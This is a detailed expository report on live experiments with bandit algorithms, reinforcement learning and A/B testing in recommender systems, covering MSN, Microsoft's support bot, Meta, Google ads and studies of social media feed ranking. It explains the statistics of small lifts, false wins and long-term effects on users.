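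Much of the MSN gain depended on constant updating. The Decision Service team trained a policy on one day's data, froze it and replayed it on the next two days. On the second day its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of updating, because a live system can't train on a whole day's data before the day is over. In another replay, a new policy learned quickly, overtaking the editors after 65,000 interactions, about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. It ended the day 42% ahead.

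The paper also gives a good reason not to rely on logs alone. The team had met several kinds of logging error in practice and recreated them in MSN's data. In one, editors override a tenth of the system's choices, and the log records each override as if the system had made it. The policy's performance in training and in testing then differed by a factor of 3. In another, the model receives a feature that reveals which article the system showed, and the two results differed by a factor of 8.7. A team looking for a 5% gain can't tolerate errors that large, and a live test would expose them.

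### Bandits against other learners

Later tests compared bandits with systems that already learned from users. *Contextual User Browsing Bandits for Large-Scale Online Mobile Recommendation* (He, An and colleagues, 2020) studied a list of 12 products in the shopping app Taobao, where a phone first shows only one product and part of the next. If a shopper clicks the top product and leaves, a simple log records the other 11 as rejected, though the shopper may never have scrolled to them. By the paper's rough estimate, this problem affects 54% of the feedback. Its version of LinUCB weights each product by the probability that the shopper saw it, which depends on the product's position and on the last click above it.

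In an offline comparison with lists of six products, the algorithm from He and colleagues produced 25.6% more lists with at least one click than a similar bandit without the correction. But the data excluded every visit without a click, and the algorithms could choose only among the 12 products each shopper had originally received. The live test lasted three days, and each of four bandits made about 5 million recommendations a day from some 40,000 available products. The new algorithm stayed ahead after the first two hours. The paper shows its live margin only in charts, and there's no reason to expect it to match the offline figure.

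*Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer series of tests, on Microsoft's customer support bot. One of the bot's tasks is to handle messages such as "i lost my email", where it can answer immediately or ask which of several topics the user means. After an answer, the bot asks whether the problem is solved. The team's main metric is the problem resolution rate, the share of sessions where the user said yes, out of those with a survey response.

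The team replaced an existing neural network with a neural linear bandit. This method uses a neural network to turn the message and a candidate topic into features, and fits a linear model to them. The uncertainty of each estimate is then easy to calculate. The resolution rate rose by 12.5%, measured on about 94,000 survey responses. The team then trained a version that was also rewarded for keeping users from asking for a human agent. It raised the resolution rate by 4.7% and cut requests for an agent by 2.3%, but a secondary measure of success fell by 1.7%.

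Finally, the team compared a fixed bandit with one that retrained its linear part every hour. Over two weeks, the updating version resolved 1.5% more problems, and a gain at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if updating had no effect. The other metrics barely changed. The updating version also explored more, so fresh data may not account for the whole difference. This is one of the more direct live measurements of what automatic updating adds. Support questions probably change more slowly than news, which may explain why the gain was tiny compared with the losses of MSN's frozen policy.

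These gains shrank from 12.5% to 4.7% to 1.5% as the product improved. Sajeev and colleagues caution that each test had its own control and traffic, so the sequence is suggestive at most.

### Reinforcement learning

A bandit credits a recommendation only with its immediate reward. Reinforcement learning can also credit it with what happens later, for example when a viewer skips a cooking video today but returns tomorrow to look for it. This matters if a company wants return visits, but later rewards are harder to attribute. If the viewer saw 40 videos today, any of them could be the reason they came back.

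REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, adjusts a network so that it becomes more likely to repeat recommendations that led to high rewards. A 2019 version for recommenders also corrects for the fact that an older system chose the recommendations in the logs. SlateQ estimates the long-term value of a list of recommendations by breaking it down into the values of its items, using a model of which item a user will pick. Sajeev and colleagues point out that this requires significant assumptions about users' behaviour.

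They considered reinforcement learning for entire support conversations, but decided it would need too many samples to start with. The network that their bandit outperformed by 12.5% had been trained by policy gradient on the same inputs. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the task was a single choice with no later consequences to learn from.

*UnifiedRL* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to the step that combines several predictions about a video into a final ranking score. X sets the weights in its published formula, whereas UnifiedRL learns how to combine the predictions as a session unfolds. Engineers still define the reward, a weighted mix of watch time, videos watched for more than 10 seconds, and actions such as likes and shares. They set the reward weights according to how each behaviour correlates with the time users spend, so the more sophisticated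 method can still end up optimising for time spent, a familiar proxy.

The engineers also report problems with the usual method of exploration, which adds random noise to the program's choices. It often took them five days or more to collect enough data for one round of training, and some of the resulting recommendations were so odd that they hurt the user experience and even drove people away.

### What exploration is worth

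Companies struggle to measure the benefits of exploration because those benefits can leak to the control group in an ordinary A/B test. Suppose a platform shows romance videos to some football fans in the test group, and a few of them love romance. If both groups share one ranking model, the model also learns to recommend romance to similar fans in the control group. Only the test group sees the exploratory videos that fail, so comparing the two groups captures the full harm of exploration but understates its benefit.

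Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, tested exploration on Meta's short-video recommender. They grouped videos into a few hundred topics and, for the test group, gave a ranking bonus to topics that a user had rarely seen. For the first three weeks, the test and control groups shared a model trained on everyone's data. The test group played more videos, but the gain then began to fade. For the next two weeks, each group had its own model trained only on its own users' data, and the gain grew again. Overall, exploration increased plays by around 0.5%.

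The later rise supports the idea that the first gain had leaked, though novelty may also have played a part. Guo and colleagues think novelty may explain an early bump in viewers' engagement with the videos. To check that the extra plays weren't just more swiping, they also tracked how often users skipped videos or watched them repeatedly. By the end, the skip rate was not significantly different from the control group's, and repeat viewing was higher.

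Separate models don't prevent a second leak between the groups. If exploration helps a new video find its first fans, the video becomes available to the control group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the catalogue, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%. The proportions need to match because 5% of users exploring the entire catalogue would barely change any one video's chances of finding fans.

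Su and colleagues reserved some slots in one group for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it lost access to these slots and had to compete with the rest. Over three months, 48% more videos went on to gather over 10,000 further positive reactions than in the group without exploration. The increase was 51% at a million reactions and 54% at 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as minor successes. Creators in the exploring group also made more successful videos, which widened the gap over time.

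To test whether users notice a larger supply of good videos, Su and colleagues randomly removed part of the catalogue for each user for four weeks, with 5% of traffic in each group. They counted satisfied daily users, meaning people who visited that day and had interactions that a model of survey answers predicted they would find satisfying. That number fell significantly. The loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the number of videos removed.

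Together, the experiments are good evidence that exploration is beneficial in the long run. However, one experiment added successful videos and the other removed videos at random, so combining their results requires assuming that gaining videos helps about as much as losing them hurts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows. They also don't report the short-term loss from the reserved slots, which is needed to calculate the net benefit.

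They also ran an ordinary A/B test of a neural linear bandit, giving the new ranking and the existing one 0.3% of traffic each for six weeks. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose steadily, which is probably the paper's strongest evidence that exploration can benefit users within weeks. Su and colleagues say that earlier work by Chen and colleagues studied how exploration helps people discover new interests and how it affects the diversity and serendipity of recommendations.

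### A policy that got worse after it passed its test

The Microsoft support bot also suggests help topics in the Windows 10 Settings app. When a user clicks "Get help" on a page, such as the printer page, the bot offers up to six topics before the user types anything. Editors used to choose the topics, but most of the app's about 200 settings pages got the same six.

Sajeev and colleagues replaced the editors' lists with a bandit that kept two records for each topic on each page: how often users clicked the topic, and how often those who answered the survey afterwards said it had solved their problem. The bandit used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each rate at random, with a wider spread when there are few data, and then acts as if those values were true. It ranked the topics by

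score = P(click) × P(solved | click)

The records updated every four hours over a moving window of recent data, and the updated policy went live without further experiments or human approval. An automated monitor could raise an alarm about unusual behaviour.

In an A/B test against the editors' lists, the bandit improved two secondary metrics. More users engaged with the bot, and more sessions ended in apparent success, meaning the user received an answer, didn't call it unhelpful and didn't ask for a human agent. The team gave the bandit nearly all the traffic but kept showing the editors' lists to a small share of users.

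Over time, the gains in the two secondary metrics shrank, and the problem resolution rate, the team's most important metric, dropped below that of the editors' lists. Sajeev and colleagues say it was crucial to keep the comparison running. Without it, the fall could have had many explanations, such as a Windows update that caused harder problems. Such an update would also have affected users who saw the editors' lists, so the comparison ruled it out.

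Sajeev and colleagues don't establish why the rate fell, but the score may explain it. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people shown topic A click it, and 60 of those say it solved their problem. For topic B, 80 click and 56 say so. A scores higher, at 0.060 against 0.056, because it solves four more problems. But 140 people click A without saying it solved their problem, compared with 24 for B, so the resolution rate among those who click is 30% for A and 70% for B. A bandit that got better at maximising this score could therefore lower the team's main metric.

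The team's solution was to change how much each record counts:

log(score) = λ × log P(click) + (1 − λ) × log P(solved | click)

The weight λ differs between settings pages and is lower where there are enough survey responses to rely on. With λ at 0.3, topic A scores 0.27 and topic B 0.37, so the order reverses.

In its own A/B test against the editors' lists, the revised bandit raised apparent successes by 2.9% and engagement by 2.1%. Its resolution rate was 1.1% higher, which could have been chance. The team launched it and again kept a small comparison running. Over several weeks, the resolution rate rose to 2.4% above that of the editors' lists, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Requests for a human agent were 4.1% lower, and the gains in apparent successes and engagement had grown to 4.7% and 4.5%.

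After launch, one bandit's results fell below those in its test and the other's rose above them. An A/B test of an ordinary software change measures something that will stay the same after launch, but a test of a policy that updates itself covers only the versions that ran during the test, not the one running three months later.

### The gains side by side

| Product | Compared with | Metric | Test | Gain |
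|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo front page | Bandit that ignores the reader | Click rate | Replay of a week's logs, not live | 12.5% |
| MSN Slate | Editors' order | Click rate | Two weeks | Over 25% |
| MSN Panel | Editors' order | Click rate | Ten times the Slate's traffic | 5.3% |
| Complex | Editors' choices | Click rate | About 35,000 events a day | Over 30% |
| TrackRevenue | Bandit that ignores context | Revenue | About 200,000 events a day | 18% |
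| Support bot, unclear messages | Policy gradient network | Problem resolution rate | 94,000 survey responses | 12.5% |
| Support bot, hourly updates | Fixed bandit | Problem resolution rate | Two weeks, 90,000 responses | 1.5% |
| Support bot, suggested topics | Editors' lists | Problem resolution rate | Several weeks, 104,000 responses | 2.4% |
| Google short videos | Existing ranking model | Topics users respond to | Six weeks, 0.3% of traffic per group | 1.25% |
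| Meta short videos | Existing ranking model | Videos played | Five weeks | About 0.5% |

The table broadly fits a pattern in which early gains over systems that treat everyone alike are large, and later gains over strong personalised systems are around 1%. The smallest gains came from the Meta and Google tests, which both started from ranking models that large teams had already tuned. The two comparisons that isolate the value of context, at Yahoo and TrackRevenue, showed gains of 12.5% and 18%.

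The pattern has exceptions. The support bot's suggested topics beat the editors by only 2.4%, while its neural linear bandit beat a learned system by 12.5%. The pattern also looks neater than it is because the metrics differ. Most of the large gains are in clicks on a single part of a page, and it's easier to raise those than to change how many videos people watch across an app or whether their printer works.

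A small lift can still add many plays on a large platform. Meta's platform has over a billion users, and if each watched 20 short videos a day, a 0.5% gain would add over 100 million plays a day. Play counts can't show whether those extra plays are worth having.

Small lifts are also hard to detect without heavy traffic. If 5% of visitors click, an A/B test needs about 5,000 visitors in each group to reliably detect a 25% lift, but about 12 million to detect a 0.5% lift. A small company may therefore get most of the large early gains from a bandit but never be able to tell whether its later improvements work. Larger companies can detect smaller improvements, which is an advantage separate from having more training data.

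Publication bias affects small figures most. Suppose a test is only large enough for measured gains above 1% to be statistically significant, and companies publish only significant results. A change that truly adds 0.5% is then published only when chance raises its measured gain above 1%, so every published figure for it is at least double the true gain. Chance can't explain MSN's 25%, but it could easily account for some of the support bot's 1.5%.

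The selection also hides systems that failed altogether, and companies have commercial reasons to be vague even about the ones that succeeded. Li and colleagues, for instance, published click rates only relative to random selection, to protect Yahoo's business information. Sajeev and colleagues are unusually open in describing a policy that went wrong. They give percentages, sample sizes and significance levels for the bandit that replaced it, but not how far the resolution rate had fallen.

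## Experiment platforms, where people propose and user data select

A bandit algorithm chooses among options people give it, such as today's articles, and cannot invent a new kind of page. Companies find such changes through A/B tests, which together form a slower learning system. People propose changes, users' behaviour determines which ones are kept, and each launched version becomes the baseline for the next test. Microsoft now runs 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

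### From idea to launch

A test starts with a hypothesis, for example that showing delivery dates will lead more of a shop's visitors to buy. Software assigns visitors to versions at random and keeps each one on the same version on later visits. The company then compares the groups on an overall evaluation criterion, a measure chosen in advance to represent its goals, and someone decides whether to launch the change.

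Choosing the criterion is the hard part. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, require one that a company can measure during the test and has reason to believe drives long-term goals. Two goals of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, were a larger share of all searches and more ad revenue. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, point out that worse search results would raise both for a while, because people would search again and click more ads. Bing's managers and analysts therefore chose to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks or sessions per user.

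### Why small effects need large platforms

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the usual rule for the number of visitors n in each group:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. With this many visitors, a test detects a real difference of size δ 80% of the time (80% power). If there is no difference, it falsely detects one 5% of the time.

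The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two groups of n visitors, which is σ√(2/n). A result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a true difference of 2.8 standard errors produces a significant result 80% of the time. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which people round up to 16σ²/δ².

Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a change would raise that by 1%, to 5.05%. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and δ is 0.0005, so each group needs 3.04 million visitors. The table shows how long the test takes at two sites with the same 5% rate.

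| Relative lift to detect | Visitors per group | Site with 10,000 new visitors a day | Site with 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,400 | 6 days | Under an hour |
| 5% | 121,600 | 24 days | Under an hour |
| 1% | 3.04 million | 20 months | 15 hours |
| 0.3% | 33.8 million | 18 years | 7 days |

In practice, companies run tests for whole weeks because people behave differently at weekends. The bottom rows are the relevant ones for a mature product. *Power Analysis is Essential* reports typical lifts below 1%, and the average successful experiment by Airbnb's search team raised bookings by 0.3%.

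### How often ideas work

Most ideas tested on experiment platforms fail. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* collects published success rates, meaning the share of tested ideas that a company believes truly improved its criterion. For each rate, it calculates how often a statistically significant win is a false alarm, assuming 80% power.

| Company or product | Success rate | Significant wins that are false |
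|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

At a 10% success rate, 1,000 tests include 100 good ideas, and tests with 80% power detect 80 of them. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5% also look significantly better by luck, which adds 22 or 23, so about 22% of the apparent wins are false. At 20% power, 53% are false. The success rates are only ballpark figures, because companies count differently and nobody knows the true rate. Still, professionals chose the ideas they tested because they expected them to work, and at some of the companies that run the most tests, nine out of ten did not.

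People are also bad at spotting good ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of Bing's ads by joining them to the line of text below. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and a developer tried it more than six months later because it was easy to code. Within hours an automatic alert flagged revenue as too high. This usually means a bug such as double billing, but the 12% increase was real. It was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone and came without significant harm to measures of user experience, and Microsoft replicated it several times. By contrast, Kohavi and Thomke report that Microsoft spent over $25 million to show Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's results, with negligible effect on engagement or revenue.

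### A few ideas carry most of the gain

Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change pays off as much as the ad headline did only once every few years. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied about 1,505 Bing experiments in *A/B Testing* (2018), a draft of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). They found that the value of ideas has extremely fat tails, meaning that very large effects are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. They estimated that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*.

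This affects how a company should divide its visitors among tests. The 6.08 million people needed to test for a 1% lift at the shop could instead fill 100 tests for a 10% lift. If one idea in 100 really adds 10%, the small tests have an 80% chance of finding it, whereas a company that runs one large test on a randomly chosen idea has a 1% chance of picking it. The small tests will also produce two or three false winners, but rerunning those takes few visitors. If no idea adds more than 1%, however, the small tests are nearly useless, because each would flag a real 1% lift about 5% of the time and a change that does nothing 2.5% of the time.

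Azevedo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their main assumptions, the best strategy depends on whether the third moment of the distribution (the average of the cubed effects) is finite. If it is, a small test rarely changes the decision, and a few large tests are best. If it is infinite, many small tests are best, because even a small test detects the huge effects that make up most of the value. Their estimates place Bing well within the infinite case. They conclude that Bing's average test was larger than necessary, and that testing ideas without screening them first would allow 20% more tests and raise gains nearly in proportion.

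*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* seems to recommend the opposite, even though Alex Deng co-wrote both papers. It advises platforms to discourage small, underpowered tests. Scale explains part of the difference. Bing's average test had about 20 million users, so a "small" test there would still be very large for most other companies. The two papers also count different losses. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, launching a useless change causes no loss, and only the average gain matters. In a real product, someone has to maintain the useless change, and other teams may copy it.

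The fat-tail estimate also rests on a few extreme results at one search engine. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and improved bookings by 6% in total. At a success rate of 8%, that is 20 successes averaging 0.3% each, which looks more like many small gains than a few large ones, though one of the 20 could have been large.

### Why the wins don't add up

If a company launches every significant winner and adds up the lifts its tests measured, the total will be too high, for the same reason that published gains are too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* cites Lee and Shen (2018), among others, on the problem.

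If each good idea in the same 1,000 tests truly adds 0.3%, the 80 that pass will show an average lift of 0.34%, because the 20 that had the lowest measured lifts by chance did not pass. The 22 or 23 useless ideas that pass will show about 0.25% each. The measured lifts add up to roughly 33%, while the true gain is 24%.

Small tests exaggerate effects far more. A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of web elements raised clicks by 55%, in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sites, each with at least about 2 million users, and measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

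Companies can correct for the winner's curse by shrinking each measured lift toward what similar ideas have delivered. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to doing this with a company's past experiments. When the true effects of ideas have fat tails, the right correction shrinks small lifts heavily and very large ones only slightly. This is the opposite of the earlier example of Goodhart's law, where extreme scores were the least trustworthy because the errors had the heavy tail. Here, averaging over millions of users keeps the errors well behaved. Bugs can still produce large errors, which is why a 12% jump in revenue set off an alarm. The Wikimedia Foundation once measured a 15% drop from rounding the corners of a donation box, but the cause was a fault in how the test assigned or recorded users.

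Even unbiased lifts may not add up. Most companies run tests in parallel and analyse each one alone, as though the gains were additive. If one team makes a notification larger and another makes it red, each change may gain 1% in its own test, but the two together may gain only 1%.

Some gains also fade. People may click a new button because it is new (a novelty effect), and a two-week test can't separate this from lasting interest. Guo and colleagues suspected that novelty contributed to the early rise in Meta's exploration test.

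Interference between users is harder to spot. One of the first conditions Kohavi, Tang and Xu list for a useful experiment is that users in one group have little or no effect on users in the other. A holiday site might have 1,000 houses, all of which will be let whatever happens. A new ranking helps its users get to the good houses first, so they book 550 and the control group books the remaining 450. The test shows a 22% lift, but the site still lets 1,000 houses after launch.

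A holdout, a group of users kept on the old version throughout, addresses several of these problems. Comparing it with everyone else measures the combined effect of the changes, including how they overlap and fade, and the result isn't inflated by selecting changes that tested well by luck. Facebook keeps such a group, and Collis used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. But the held-out users miss out on every improvement, and engineers have to keep the old version running. A holdout also doesn't remove interference, because its users still compete with everyone else for the same houses.

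### Google's extra ads

Showing more ads on a search page raises revenue the same day, and an ordinary A/B test will confirm it. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how their team at Google found this result misleading. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that the extra ads are worse on average than the ones already there. People who see worse ads gradually look at and click on ads less. The researchers call this ads blindness, and the opposite change ads sightedness.

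Running the test for longer isn't enough to isolate the effect. The immediate gain from extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and these swings can be larger than the slow change in users' habits. The team tried to adjust for them statistically and found it basically impossible.

They changed the experiment instead. First, they added a post-period, in which both groups see identical pages after the test. If the group that used to see extra ads still clicks less, its habits must have changed, because nothing else now differs. They also compared the groups on identical pages before the test to check that the assignment was sound. But the post-period gives an answer only after the test ends, and a test typically lasted about three months.

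A second design gave results while the experiment was still running. Every day, software drew a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally saw the standard number of ads, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. On day 60, the new sample and the long-running group saw the same kind of page, but only the long-running group had had two months of extra ads, so any difference in clicking was due to that experience.

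The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same speed. A short test can therefore be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that extra ads raise clicks by 4% at once, while users' willingness to click falls toward a level 6% lower, covering half the remaining distance every 30 days. After two weeks clicks are up 2.3%, so the company launches the extra ads. After three months clicks are down 1.5%, and they eventually settle about 2.2% below where they started.

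Running a three-month study for every proposal is impractical, so the team built models that predict the long-term response from what a short test can measure. The main predictor was ad quality, which *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) defines by how relevant an ad is and how good the page it links to is. The team then used the predictions as a new overall evaluation criterion for ordinary tests. Each long study gave only one data point, so they chose simple models. These worked for many changes to which ads appear, but changes to the design of the page showing the ads were much harder to predict.

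Based on these results, Google changed the ranking in its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for users and for the business, but they give no figures. They checked for errors, for example by testing whether larger changes in ad load had larger effects, and they argue that a flaw in the method would be unlikely to track ad quality so closely. LinkedIn's engineers later ran long-run experiments on the ads in their own feed, which *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes.

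The new criterion is still a proxy. Google could see the damage from extra ads because annoyed users eventually click less, which costs Google money. None of these designs would have detected harm that left clicking unchanged.

### A/B tests and bandits

*Accelerated learning from recommender systems using multi-armed bandit* (Hejazinia, Eastman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Vrbo, a holiday rental site, combines the two methods. A bandit first compares up to six recommendation algorithms for one or two weeks, and the winner then goes through an A/B test of about four weeks. Six A/B tests in a row would take about six months.

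The bandit is faster because it shifts visitors away from weaker versions. Each night it uses Thompson sampling, as Microsoft's support bot did, to set the next day's traffic shares. It also loses fewer sales during the test. If one version sells to 5% of visitors and another to 4%, an A/B test that splits 100,000 visitors evenly loses about 500 sales compared with showing everyone the better version. A bandit that shows the weaker version to only 10,000 of them loses about 100.

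But a bandit also makes versions harder to compare, because it changes their shares of traffic during the test. Suppose two versions are identical, and each sells to 4% of visitors on weekdays and 8% at weekends. A bandit splits 10,000 weekday visitors evenly, then sends B nine-tenths of 10,000 weekend visitors because B did slightly better by chance. Overall, A sells to 4.7% of its visitors and B to 6.6%, so B appears 41% better. Analysts can correct for this by comparing the versions within each day. They also need special methods to test significance, because the standard formula assumes that group sizes don't depend on the results. Vrbo guarantees every algorithm a minimum share of traffic, so an algorithm that starts badly on an unusual day can recover.

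An advertising platform's learning software can spoil an experiment. The article on rounded corners included a second study, run through Google Ads, whose software sends each ad to the people most likely to click it. The researchers planned an even split, but one version was shown 65,495 times and the other 83,331. The two versions also went to different kinds of people, so the study can't show that the corners had any effect.

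A bandit also needs a quick reward. Vrbo's bandit optimised clicks, though the company earns money from bookings. In its A/B test, the winner of an earlier round raised clicks by 10.8% and bookings by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 0.87 points on bookings. The winner's offline scores for predicting bookings had been worse than those of the existing algorithm. These results are the strongest reason in the paper for keeping the A/B test as the final step.

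Azevedo and colleagues describe when to use each method. Bandits suit mutually exclusive options whose performance during learning matters, such as headlines that will be stale tomorrow. A/B tests suit changes that a company can launch together and keep for years, because losses during a week-long test then matter little.

Responsibility is easier to trace in an A/B test than with a bandit. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 141 studies and found that some people design the concept and set up the test, while others supervise it and judge the result. So if a launch does harm, there is a decision to examine and usually a person who made it. With a bandit, people are responsible for the reward, the list of options and the limits, but nobody chose what a given visitor saw. Vrbo's engineers kept some control by adding a blacklist that removes a faulty algorithm the next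 day, and by deciding case by case which algorithms move on to the A/B test.

### If software supplies the ideas

Software already does some of the screening before live tests. The 2026 scaling-law method for recommenders, for example, uses small models to predict whether a new feature will help at full scale. Azevedo and colleagues' results suggest caution about such filters in a product with fat tails. A filter that is right about typical ideas can still reject the rare one that matters, as Bing's managers nearly did.

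If ideas were generated automatically, the number of users available for testing would limit how fast a product improved. Suppose an AI system could propose as many changes as a company wanted to test, but only 1% of them were any good. Of 1,000 tests at the usual standard, 8 would find real improvements and about 25 would be false alarms, so about three in four apparent improvements would be false. Requiring a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.05 would cut the false share to about 6%, but each test would then need more than twice as many visitors.

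## Experiments on whether engagement tracks what users want

Most of the tests described so far counted what users did. Academic researchers have also tested whether users are better off, mainly on social media feeds. Their experiments address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether ranking by engagement increases use, whether users say they prefer the resulting feed, and whether it changes their political attitudes or wellbeing. Researchers usually compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first.

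### Use goes up

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people who kept the ranked feed on Facebook spent 1.73 times as much time there each day as the average US user. Those on the chronological feed spent 1.37 times as much, so the chronological feed cut use by about a fifth.

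Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people on chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a 2023 experiment that paid X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance.

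### What users say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, saying whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter and how it made them feel.

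Users rated the algorithm's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random post from the algorithm's list would be rated higher than a random chronological post about 52 times in 100. For political posts, users rated the algorithm's selections 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, so under the same assumption the algorithm's post would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100.

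Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. So the ranking that raised use picked political posts that people wanted less than the chronological ones. Its nonpolitical picks presumably did a little better than chronological picks, since its overall average was higher. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which engagement is a good guide to what users want unless some content has a strong impulsive pull.

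The algorithm's political posts were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, its posts expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's posts would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. In the survey, readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

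The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty posts in a row may have tired some of them. The study also covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues got similar results when a language model judged the posts' tone and hostility, so the readers' own politics probably don't explain the differences in content.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment offers indirect evidence on what users want. X shows the algorithmic feed by default, so the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. Yet they used X more when the researchers paid them to switch to the algorithmic feed. People may deliberately choose the feed that holds their attention less, though these users followed the news more than others and may not be typical.

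A chronological feed is a poor stand-in for what users want. On Facebook in 2020, it cut uncivil posts by 43% but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* pointed out that such a feed includes posts from every group a person has joined and doesn't downrank posts from people who post constantly. An algorithm could easily do better than a chronological feed and still be far from what users would choose.

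### Attitudes change little

Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. Participants rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer". Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50.

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
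| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | No political ads | 6 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved up or down | 10 days | Feelings toward the other party about 2 points colder or warmer |
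| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new ranking methods | 6 months | Gap about 1.5 points smaller |

The null results came despite substantial changes to the feed. Removing reshared posts more than halved the share of political news and left people knowing less about current events, but had no significant effect on polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Nyhan and colleagues, found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes specified in advance. It notes that explicitly political posts make up only a small part of what people see on Facebook. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott and colleagues, also found no effect from removing political ads, in an experiment with over 60,000 users.

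These experiments are good evidence against large effects, but very small ones are hard to exclude. The five new ranking methods produced a change of 0.027 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule that A/B testers use, detecting a change that small takes about 22,000 people per group, though comparing each person's answers before and after reduces that number considerably. Gauthier and colleagues' figures for switching the algorithm on still imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations either way, too wide to rule out a change of 0.027.

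The 2020 experiments are also harder to interpret because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked on them with the academics. Under their agreement, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. According to Iyer, Michael Wagner, an academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had compromised the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

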